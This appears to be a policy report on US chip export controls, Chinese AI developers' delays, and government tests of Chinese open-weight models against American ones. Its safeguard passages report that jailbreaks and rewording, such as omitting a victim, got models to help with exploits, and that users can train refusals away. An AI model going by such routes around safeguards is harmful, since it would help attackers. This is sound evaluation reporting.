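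Companies could also rent chips in other countries without importing them. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By then it could be roughly a third of China's AI compute, according to an Institute for Progress estimate reported in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan Ho-him, 2026). The New York Times found that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

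*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that rented chips were decisive in the development of Kimi K3. Renting may also explain the White House's accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on restricted chips, because a Chinese company could use chips in a third country that Nvidia could not sell to China. BIS has since made claims about the legality of such arrangements that the law firm Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Whether or not they are legal, these arrangements make K3 a poor example of what a developer can do without the best chips.

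The limits still had an effect. The researcher on Bloomberg estimated that the United States had about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing and China had 10 per cent, a gap that rented chips would narrow but not close. The effect varied between companies. DeepSeek began with its parent's A100s, while Moonshot came to depend on renting chips abroad. Z.ai has been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025, so its suppliers need a licence to provide it with almost any American technology, and it has opened part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips.

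### The loss of the H800

The rules that ended H800 sales took effect in November 2023, and the next fourteen months were the most successful yet for Chinese developers. DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, Alibaba released Qwen2.5 that September, and DeepSeek released V3 in December and R1 in January 2025. This sequence closely fits the view that scarcity drives progress.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which the 2023 rules had taken off the market about a year earlier. It could not buy more, which probably kept its cluster small, but it could still use the ones it owned. It could also buy H20s, whose fast memory suits reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the best. For a company like DeepSeek, the rules changed which chips it could add but probably did not reduce its total compute.

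It is also unclear whether the chip rules prompted DeepSeek's inventions. V2 introduced latent attention six months after the H800 rules took effect, but Liang has said a team spent months getting it to work, so DeepSeek may have started the project before it knew it would lose the H800.

### The H20 restriction and its reversal

In April 2025 Nvidia announced that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. In July it said that the US government had promised to grant the licences. Alibaba released Qwen3 two weeks after the restriction, Moonshot released Kimi K2 in the week of the government's promise, and Z.ai released GLM-4.5 before the end of July.

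These releases show only that a three-month interruption did not stop models already far along in development. V3's final training run alone took eight weeks, after hundreds of earlier experiments. The H20 is mainly an inference chip, so a shortage would have reduced the number of users a company could serve before it affected the quality of its next model. Smuggling was still near its peak and may have made up for some of the lost sales.

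The American reversal did not restore the supply either. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. From that summer, both Beijing and Washington were limiting the supply. Chinese officials apparently thought that guaranteed customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers mattered more than extra compute for AI developers.

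DeepSeek's release dates fit the view that scarcity slows a developer down. DeepSeek took seven months to get from V2 to V3 but sixteen to get from V3 to V4, and ChinaTalk linked V4's delay to moving training software to Huawei's chips. However, DeepSeek published improved versions of V3 in the meantime, and V4 was a much more ambitious model, so the longer gap is only suggestive.

### The opening to the H200

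The US government agreed to H200 sales to China in December 2025. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge licence applications for such chips. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It does arithmetic faster than the H20 and has faster links than the H800, so Chinese companies could in principle buy a chip of this class with its full link speed for the first time since 2022.

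Beijing again held up imports. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Later that month, it reported that the government had approved a first batch, mainly for large internet companies. By November, according to Chan Ho-him, Nvidia had told the Associated Press that it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200.

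Some chips reached developers in the first half of 2026. Liang told investors in May that most of DeepSeek's 20,000 or so H-series equivalents had arrived in the previous month or two, though it isn't known whether they were H200s or how they reached the company. In July Moonshot released K3, its strongest model until then, built with a large supply of rented Nvidia chips. K3 is some evidence against the idea that easier access to chips makes developers complacent, though its gain in efficiency was no greater than the field's usual progress.

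### The rule of November 2026

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese customers and that the United States suspects it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The following week, on 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on renting chips abroad, which took effect on the 19th. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) states that the rule aims to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries.

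According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rental itself does not need a licence. The rule also covers compute provided to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Compute is significant if it totals more than 12 million TPP, BIS's measure of a chip's arithmetic speed. BIS adds up data centres that share their workload over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites.

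Cornelißen puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster 2.7 times as large. On 750 H100s running at the speed V3's chips reached, that training would have taken about five months instead of eight weeks. K3 uses nearly three times as many parameters per token as V3, so training it on the same number of tokens with those 750 chips would take more than a year. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips in one place for experiments and smaller models, but not for a competitive flagship.

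The rule also requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Framework, including the unused control on model weights. The administration had already given up on the framework in May 2025.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". So Chinese developers could keep using much of their rented compute in November. The threat is mainly to an operator's future chip supply, which gives operators that want to keep buying from Nvidia a strong reason to comply. Others may continue without a licence.

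The market seems to have reacted before the deadline. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia began to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 per cent in November, from $7.72 to $7.19, though a fall that small could have other causes.

China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS issued the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

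### The reported delays

Within ten days, executives or unnamed insiders at four Chinese companies had described actual or possible setbacks.

| Company | Setback | Cause given | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Next Hunyuan model will take longer to train | Chip rule | Its president, on an earnings call |
| Alibaba | Cloud growth may slow from 53% to between 30% and 45% | Chip rule | Its chief executive, on an earnings call |
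| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its November date | Partly safeguards against distillation | Unnamed people, to Reuters |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 may slip to early 2027 or later | Chip rule | Unnamed person, to Reuters |
| Moonshot | Work has already slowed | Safeguards against distillation | Unnamed person, to Reuters |
| Moonshot | Gap between major models may grow from six months to a year or more | Complete loss of computing abroad | Unnamed people, to Reuters |

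Tencent's statement is the most useful, because a listed company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. Its president, Martin Lau, said on the call that the rule "sets everyone back in China" (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, saw no effect on the cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. The shortage therefore affects training at Tencent much more than inference. A company in that position has little need to publish its weights so that others can run its models. Moonshot's position was different, because it ran out of capacity for new subscribers in July.

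Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it was too early to know how the rule would affect the Qwen models. He also said that chips from Alibaba's own design division, T-Head, could already train very large models, and that production would increase in 2027 or 2028. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it has an interest in praising the chips. Wu's forecast that cloud growth would not recover to 50 per cent or more until 2028 is easier to believe because it is less flattering to the company.

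Moonshot insiders warned that if the company lost all of its computing abroad, which has not happened, Kimi K4 would slip from about January 2027 to the middle of that year. The formula for catching up makes an extra six months plausible. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, that delay corresponds to losing about 42 per cent of a company's compute, and at 10-fold a year to losing 68 per cent. Either share is believable for a company that rents abroad to train its models. Moonshot is trying to avoid the loss by renting in Europe, and it plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

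People inside these companies expect the chip shortage to delay their models. Nobody at Tencent or Moonshot is reported to have said that the shortage would lead to better methods that make up the lost time, although Lin and Liang had both praised scarcity's effect on efficiency. They do expect innovation in hardware. Lau thought the controls would "speed up" China's chip industry, and experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) agreed that the new limits add to the incentive to make advanced chips in China. This is also induced innovation, but it replaces the scarce chips rather than using them more efficiently.

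### Safeguards against distillation

The chip rule came while American companies were making their models harder to copy. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as facing both pressures at once. Anthropic introduced its latest defences in October 2026. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), one of them, called preserved thinking, makes the model's reasoning harder to extract by stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic also separated its older and newer models more strictly.

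These defences explain the problems up to late November better than the chip rule does. GLM-5.5 missed its target date in the same month that the rule appeared, when operators still had until February to get licences. One of Reuters's sources blamed the missed date partly on the safeguards and mentioned the chip rule only as a reason for further delay. Word of the rule had been out since August, so cautious data centres might already have turned Chinese customers away, but Reuters's sources did not say so.

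According to a source cited in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Moonshot responded to the safeguards by starting to distil models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases made them attractive substitutes. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately comment. If the report is accurate, one company's defences mostly shift distillation to its competitors' models, and they can cause a lasting delay only if all the leading developers adopt them.

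If Moonshot and Z.ai's models were delayed when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy, the two Chinese companies' earlier speed came partly from copying, as Anthropic had alleged. That weakens the case that they kept up through efficiency learned from scarcity. However, the evidence is an anonymous account of only two companies, and a developer whose model is late may prefer to blame American obstruction rather than its own engineering.

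### Z.ai's answer with GLM-5.4

Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It built the model on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion, a range that includes Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. If Z.ai is right, this looks like the kind of advance that scarcity is supposed to produce, and Z.ai is one of the companies under the tightest restrictions.

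But a model's parameter count doesn't measure how much compute it uses. GLM-5.4 is apparently a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers more than once. Reusing layers saves memory because there are fewer parameters to store, but each extra pass requires more arithmetic. A looped model can therefore match a model several times its size without a similar reduction in the compute needed to train or run it. To show that GLM-5.4 makes better use of scarce chips, Z.ai would have to compare the operations used in training, or the chip-hours needed to serve the same number of users.

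GLM-5.4 also came out four days after the rule took effect, so the rule cannot have inspired its design, though years of tight supply may have. A model with fewer parameters is easier to fit on chips with less memory, which would be useful to a company moving to Chinese hardware. Still, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 while its larger model was late and kept working on GLM-5.5, so it evidently did not see the smaller model as a replacement.

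### What to watch in 2027

The November reports are decent evidence that Chinese developers expect to lose time, but they cannot show how much. They cover less than two weeks, and most of the details about the start-ups come from unnamed Reuters sources, who may want Washington to soften the rule or Beijing to help. Even the larger forecasts are of a delay rather than a collapse. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns in its headline of a lag of up to nine months, but in May Liang had already estimated that China was 6 to 18 months behind.

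Policy may also change again before any effect is visible. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December), Rhodium Group described a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, but thought something in between was more likely. BIS is taking comments on its rule until 19 January, and it could grant many licences or hardly any.

If Moonshot releases Kimi K4 in January 2027, either it lost access to foreign computing too late to affect the model or it found a way around the loss. A mid-2027 release would fit the company's warning, but the safeguards against distillation will also have been in place for months by then, so it will be hard to tell which caused the delay. Alibaba's next model may be a clearer test because the company has said it will train it on Chinese chips, according to EconoTimes. Alibaba has enough money and engineers that a long delay or a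 weak model would suggest that the hardware was the cause.

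## Government and independent tests of how near the frontier the models are

Independent tests put the best Chinese open-weight models of spring and summer 2026 about four to eight months behind the best American models on the market. The developers' own figures and some popular rankings put them only weeks behind. These estimates differ mainly because they rely on different tests. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), do the most careful testing.

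### How testers turn scores into months

Testers measure a Chinese model's lag by finding when the best American model had the same ability. Suppose the best American models scored 50 in January, 60 in April and 70 in July, and a Chinese model released in July scores 57. It has passed the January model but not the April one, so it is between three and six months behind. If American progress was steady from January to April, the lag is 3.9 months.

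The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap, which can only be forecast, is the time a Chinese developer will need to match today's best American model.

A tester can also draw a straight line through each country's record-setting models and measure the distance between the two lines. The result depends less on which country released a model most recently, but one exceptional model hardly changes it. The date of measurement matters too. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that China appears to fall a day further behind every day until its next release, and then to catch up all at once.

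### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks were held out, meaning their questions are not public, which makes them harder to train for. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
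| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
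| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on one of the science tests, but it was far behind on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek had included in its own report. V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's.

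CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to make V4 look bad. It also ran the published weights on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA score, so a faulty set-up is unlikely.

To combine the results, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

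p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A program then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

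GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 Pro has 800, a difference of 460. The ratio of their odds is therefore

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

CAISI also gives a rounded conversion of threefold for every 200 points, which makes the ratio about 12.5. Given the margins of error on the two scores, the ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to 18. With a ratio of 14, V4 should solve about 7 per cent of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, and 88 per cent of those that GPT-5.5 solves 99 per cent of the time. The same difference in ability is obvious on hard tasks but easy to miss on easy ones, such as the mathematics problems that both models now nearly always solve.

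CAISI compared V4's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was about as good and not much more expensive per token. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that allowed a comparison, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. In an earlier comparison, in September 2025, CAISI found that an American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance.

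### Objections to the eight-month figure

The eight-month figure depends on how CAISI weights its tests. Each of the five fields counts equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only one of the nine benchmarks that tested abstract reasoning, so it counted as much as the three mathematics competitions together. Someone who cares about mathematics and science could reasonably say that V4 was much less than eight months behind.

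CAISI's formula also describes a model's ability with a single number, which is a simplification, since V4 beats Opus 4.6 at mathematics and loses badly to it at hacking. CAISI limits how many tokens a model can use on a task. That is fair for comparing ability, but V4's tokens are cheap, so a user with a fixed budget could let it work for longer or try more often.

People also have reason to question CAISI's independence because, like BIS, it is part of the Commerce Department. When CAISI published its 2025 evaluation, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it made clear that "American AI dominates". But other officials in Washington have a reason to stress how good the Chinese models are. In a joint report calling for action against these models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists "near-frontier performance" among the causes of their spread in the American economy.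 CAISI also found that V4 was usually cheaper than its American equivalent, which did not flatter American companies.

The same pattern appeared before V4, when CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93 per cent on the SMT mathematics problems, slightly more than GPT-5, but only 40 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges on which GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent.

### The British hacking study

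AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures only hacking ability. AISI used two methods to test V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June.

One test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI classed 18 as suitable for a technical person who is not a security expert, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

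The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even when it was new.

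AISI therefore estimates an overall gap of four to seven months, down from the six to ten it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the network attack result less because it has only a few such simulations. A model that stalls in one may also be failing to sustain a long plan rather than lacking a particular hacking skill. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) takes the wider gap on long tasks as a sign that open models generalise less well than closed ones, and describes them as sometimes strong only on the surface.

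The open models were much cheaper. At list prices, a full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 70 attempts at the network attack with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. That helps only if V4 Pro can sometimes succeed, and a real company might notice the failed attempts.

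CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and reached the same conclusion about hacking. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. The two bodies used different tasks, which makes their shared conclusion more credible.

CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level in overall ability with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. V4's lag was eight months, but the improvement is less certain than it looks. GLM-5.2 scored within about two percentage points of V4 on all seven tests that didn't involve hacking. The published results for GLM-5.2 also leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly. China's overall lag may therefore have shrunk mainly because GLM-5.2 is better at hacking and because CAISI changed its tests.

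Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. On PortBench, whose questions Z.ai could not have seen, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on two tests.

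In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's success rate well, and it could be below 1 per cent or above 40. But one success shows that K3 can take over a small, poorly defended network by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure that a route to the end existed.

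The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The top American models, which the agencies did not name, averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

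The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 achieved it for none. A model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of failing on all 41, so K3 may have some ability to do this, but it is clearly far behind.

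The agencies did not convert these results into a lag in months, but CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment allows a rough comparison. It reports a score of 41 per cent on the same benchmark for GPT-5.5, which came out in April. K3 had not matched that by mid-July, so it was probably more than three months behind in writing exploits. The set-ups differed slightly, though, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in one test and 24 per cent in the other.

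### Safeguards and biology

K3's safeguards never stopped it from writing exploits or attacking the simulated network. V4 Pro had occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but it complied when the testers asked again.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was worded. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even when the testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. But it refused none of CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the same kind of work without mentioning a victim. GLM-5.2 still resisted jailbreaks better than DeepSeek's 2025 models. The most secure of those complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

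These results are a best case for open weights, since users can train the refusals away. To find out what the models could do, the agencies in the K3 comparison switched off the filters that American companies place around their models. Ordinary customers still face those filters, so a criminal might get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model.

There is much less evidence about biology, the field that most worries supporters of non-proliferation. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. It did not check whether the answers were correct. thezvi reports that K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro, which tests judgement in long computational biology problems. No earlier open model had come close, and Anthropic's Fable 5 refused most of the questions.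 K3's score is a reason to test biological skills as thoroughly as hacking, though it does not show that K3 is dangerous, because analysing genetic data is different from making a pathogen.

### K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 had caught up with models that led the field "just weeks ago". It cited the voting site Arena, where K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and beat Opus 4.8 in the general ranking. Opus 4.8 was seven weeks old, so the claim was accurate by Arena's rankings.

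Moonshot was more modest and said that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. According to scaling01, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and beat Fable 5 on 12 of them. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long texts.

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, third in the world and close to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Using this index, scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the frontier, but considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability, because agent work and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of it.

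Epoch AI's Capabilities Index works more like CAISI's. It combines many benchmarks through item response theory and also estimates how well each one separates strong models from weak ones. Using early results, scaling01 put K3 at 155.5 on this scale, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which means a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. On Epoch AI's difficult mathematics problems, K3 was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. thezvi thought K3 was at least four months behind and guessed six.

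| Model | Source of the estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's results | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General ability | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
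| Kimi K3 | scaling01, from Artificial Analysis | Mostly agent work and coding | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, from Epoch AI's index | General ability | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | thezvi | Overall judgement | At least 4, probably 6 months |

Chinese models do not always do badly on private tests. K3 came second to Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's private benchmark of office work, in which models read thousands of files and produce spreadsheets and presentations. The subject of a test seems to matter at least as much as whether its questions are public. K3 was close to the frontier in office work and web design, but well behind in hard mathematics and in writing exploits.

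K3 was also more expensive to use than earlier Chinese models. It cost 94 cents per task on the Intelligence Index, almost as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. GLM-5.2 cost 32 cents and V4 Pro 4 cents. In the private office test, K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more than Opus 4.8.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put it at around 3 per cent. Such figures are a poor guide to the gap in time or ability. For example, V4 Pro was only six points behind GPT-5.5 on the GPQA science questions, but it got two and a half times as many wrong.

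### Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Alibaba said in July that its Qwen3.8 was "second only to Fable 5". The Next Web's *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* noted that the company had offered no proof. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, so outsiders can now check the claim. AISI had planned to run its full set of hacking tests on K3 once the weights were public. Neither government body appears to have published results for Qwen3.8-Max, or further results for K3, by early December.

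Moonshot released its next model, K3.1 Pro, in October. It has the same pretraining as K3, with further training on top. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares the two models on Artificial Analysis's tests. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis had revised since July, and K3 scored 44. On an index of hacking skills, the score rose from 41 to 64 per cent, and on one of the hacking tests it rose from 58 to 95.

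The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason K3 had been weak at hacking, and thezvi cites a similar idea. If K3 had learned largely from Fable's answers, and Fable refuses to help with hacking, K3 would have learned little about it. K3.1 Pro's results fit this explanation, since more training on the same base model removed much of the weakness within about three months. They are also a further sign that a test at release can underestimate what published weights will eventually do.

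K3.1 Pro improved much less at science, with its score on a set of hard physics problems rising from 23 to 25 per cent. In Moonshot's own comparison, it scored 38 per cent on a test of scientific computing, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63 and GPT-6 Astra 68. K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task on the revised index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that, on another index, K3.1 Pro matched an American closed model within 93 days. But the best closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead on the Intelligence Index in early December, so K3.1 Pro could be more than three months behind the leader.

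### Unreleased models and faster progress

All these lags are measured from the date an American company released its model, but the company has the model earlier. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations. The public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, on 9 June. Counting from June instead of February makes the lag three and a half months shorter. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend about a month longer on safety testing. It also thinks the American companies were holding back their best models in mid-2026.

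In July, scaling01 forecast that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and March 2027. That would be 9 to 11 months after Anthropic announced the model and 10 to 12 months after Anthropic's staff began using it. For non-proliferation, it is better to count from when staff began using the model, because the critical period for defenders begins then.

Models also improve more in a month than they used to. thezvi writes that "the months are denser now" and doubts that AISI's narrower lag means a smaller difference in ability. A common measure of progress is the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, which scaling01 says has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's. If the length had doubled only every six months in 2025, the eight-month midpoint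 of AISI's old range would have been 1.3 doublings. The midpoint of the new range, five and a half months, is 1.4 doublings at the current rate. Chinese developers could thus have cut their lag by almost a third without getting any closer in ability.

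## Who uses the models, and what misuse has been recorded

People download more open-weight models from China than from any other country, but mostly small ones well behind the frontier. The largest, such as Kimi K3, need hardware that few people own, so most users use them through a hosting company. Criminals and spies are using AI more, but very few public reports of misuse identify a Chinese open-weight model, and the best-documented large case involves a closed American model.

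### What the download counts measure

The two most quoted figures for China's share of downloads from Hugging Face are 17.1 per cent, for the year to August 2025, and 41 per cent, from the spring of 2026. They were counted in different ways, so the gap between them is not evidence of a rapid rise.

The lower figure comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which used Hugging Face's internal records. The paper counted only one download per user per day, so that programs repeatedly fetching the same file would not inflate the total. It also left out models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps downloading models that hardly anyone still uses. Of the remaining downloads, 57.6 per cent were of models published by individuals and online groups that the paper did not assign to any country. Many of these publish compressed or adapted copies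 of other people's models. The most downloaded publisher, with 16.4 per cent, was a community that repackages models for LM Studio, an app for running them at home. A download of such a copy of DeepSeek's R1 did not add to the Chinese total.

Hugging Face (2026) published the higher figure for the previous year in March, without explaining how it had treated repeat downloads or repackaged copies. The counting method can greatly affect the result. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives China 44.2 per cent of downloads for popular new models in 2025, citing the same research project that produced the 17.1 per cent. The article's total of about 6 billion downloads is nearly three times what Longpre and colleagues counted over five years, so it probably comes from the project's public dashboard, which cannot remove repeats. AI World points out that some people download a model repeatedly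 just to make it look popular.

Raw download counts also favour small models that other software fetches automatically. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model several years old, turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search program can compare them. It had about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. All of Alibaba's Qwen models together had about 2.045 billion. A bank that downloads a Qwen model once for 50,000 employees adds one to the count, while a start-up whose test software downloads the model 50 times a day adds over 18,000 a year.

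Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), published by a Chinese trade promotion body, reports that this total is cumulative and includes websites other than Hugging Face, such as China's ModelScope. However, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba reached it in six months. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen would still lead even if the counts were well off, since Google's models had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million.

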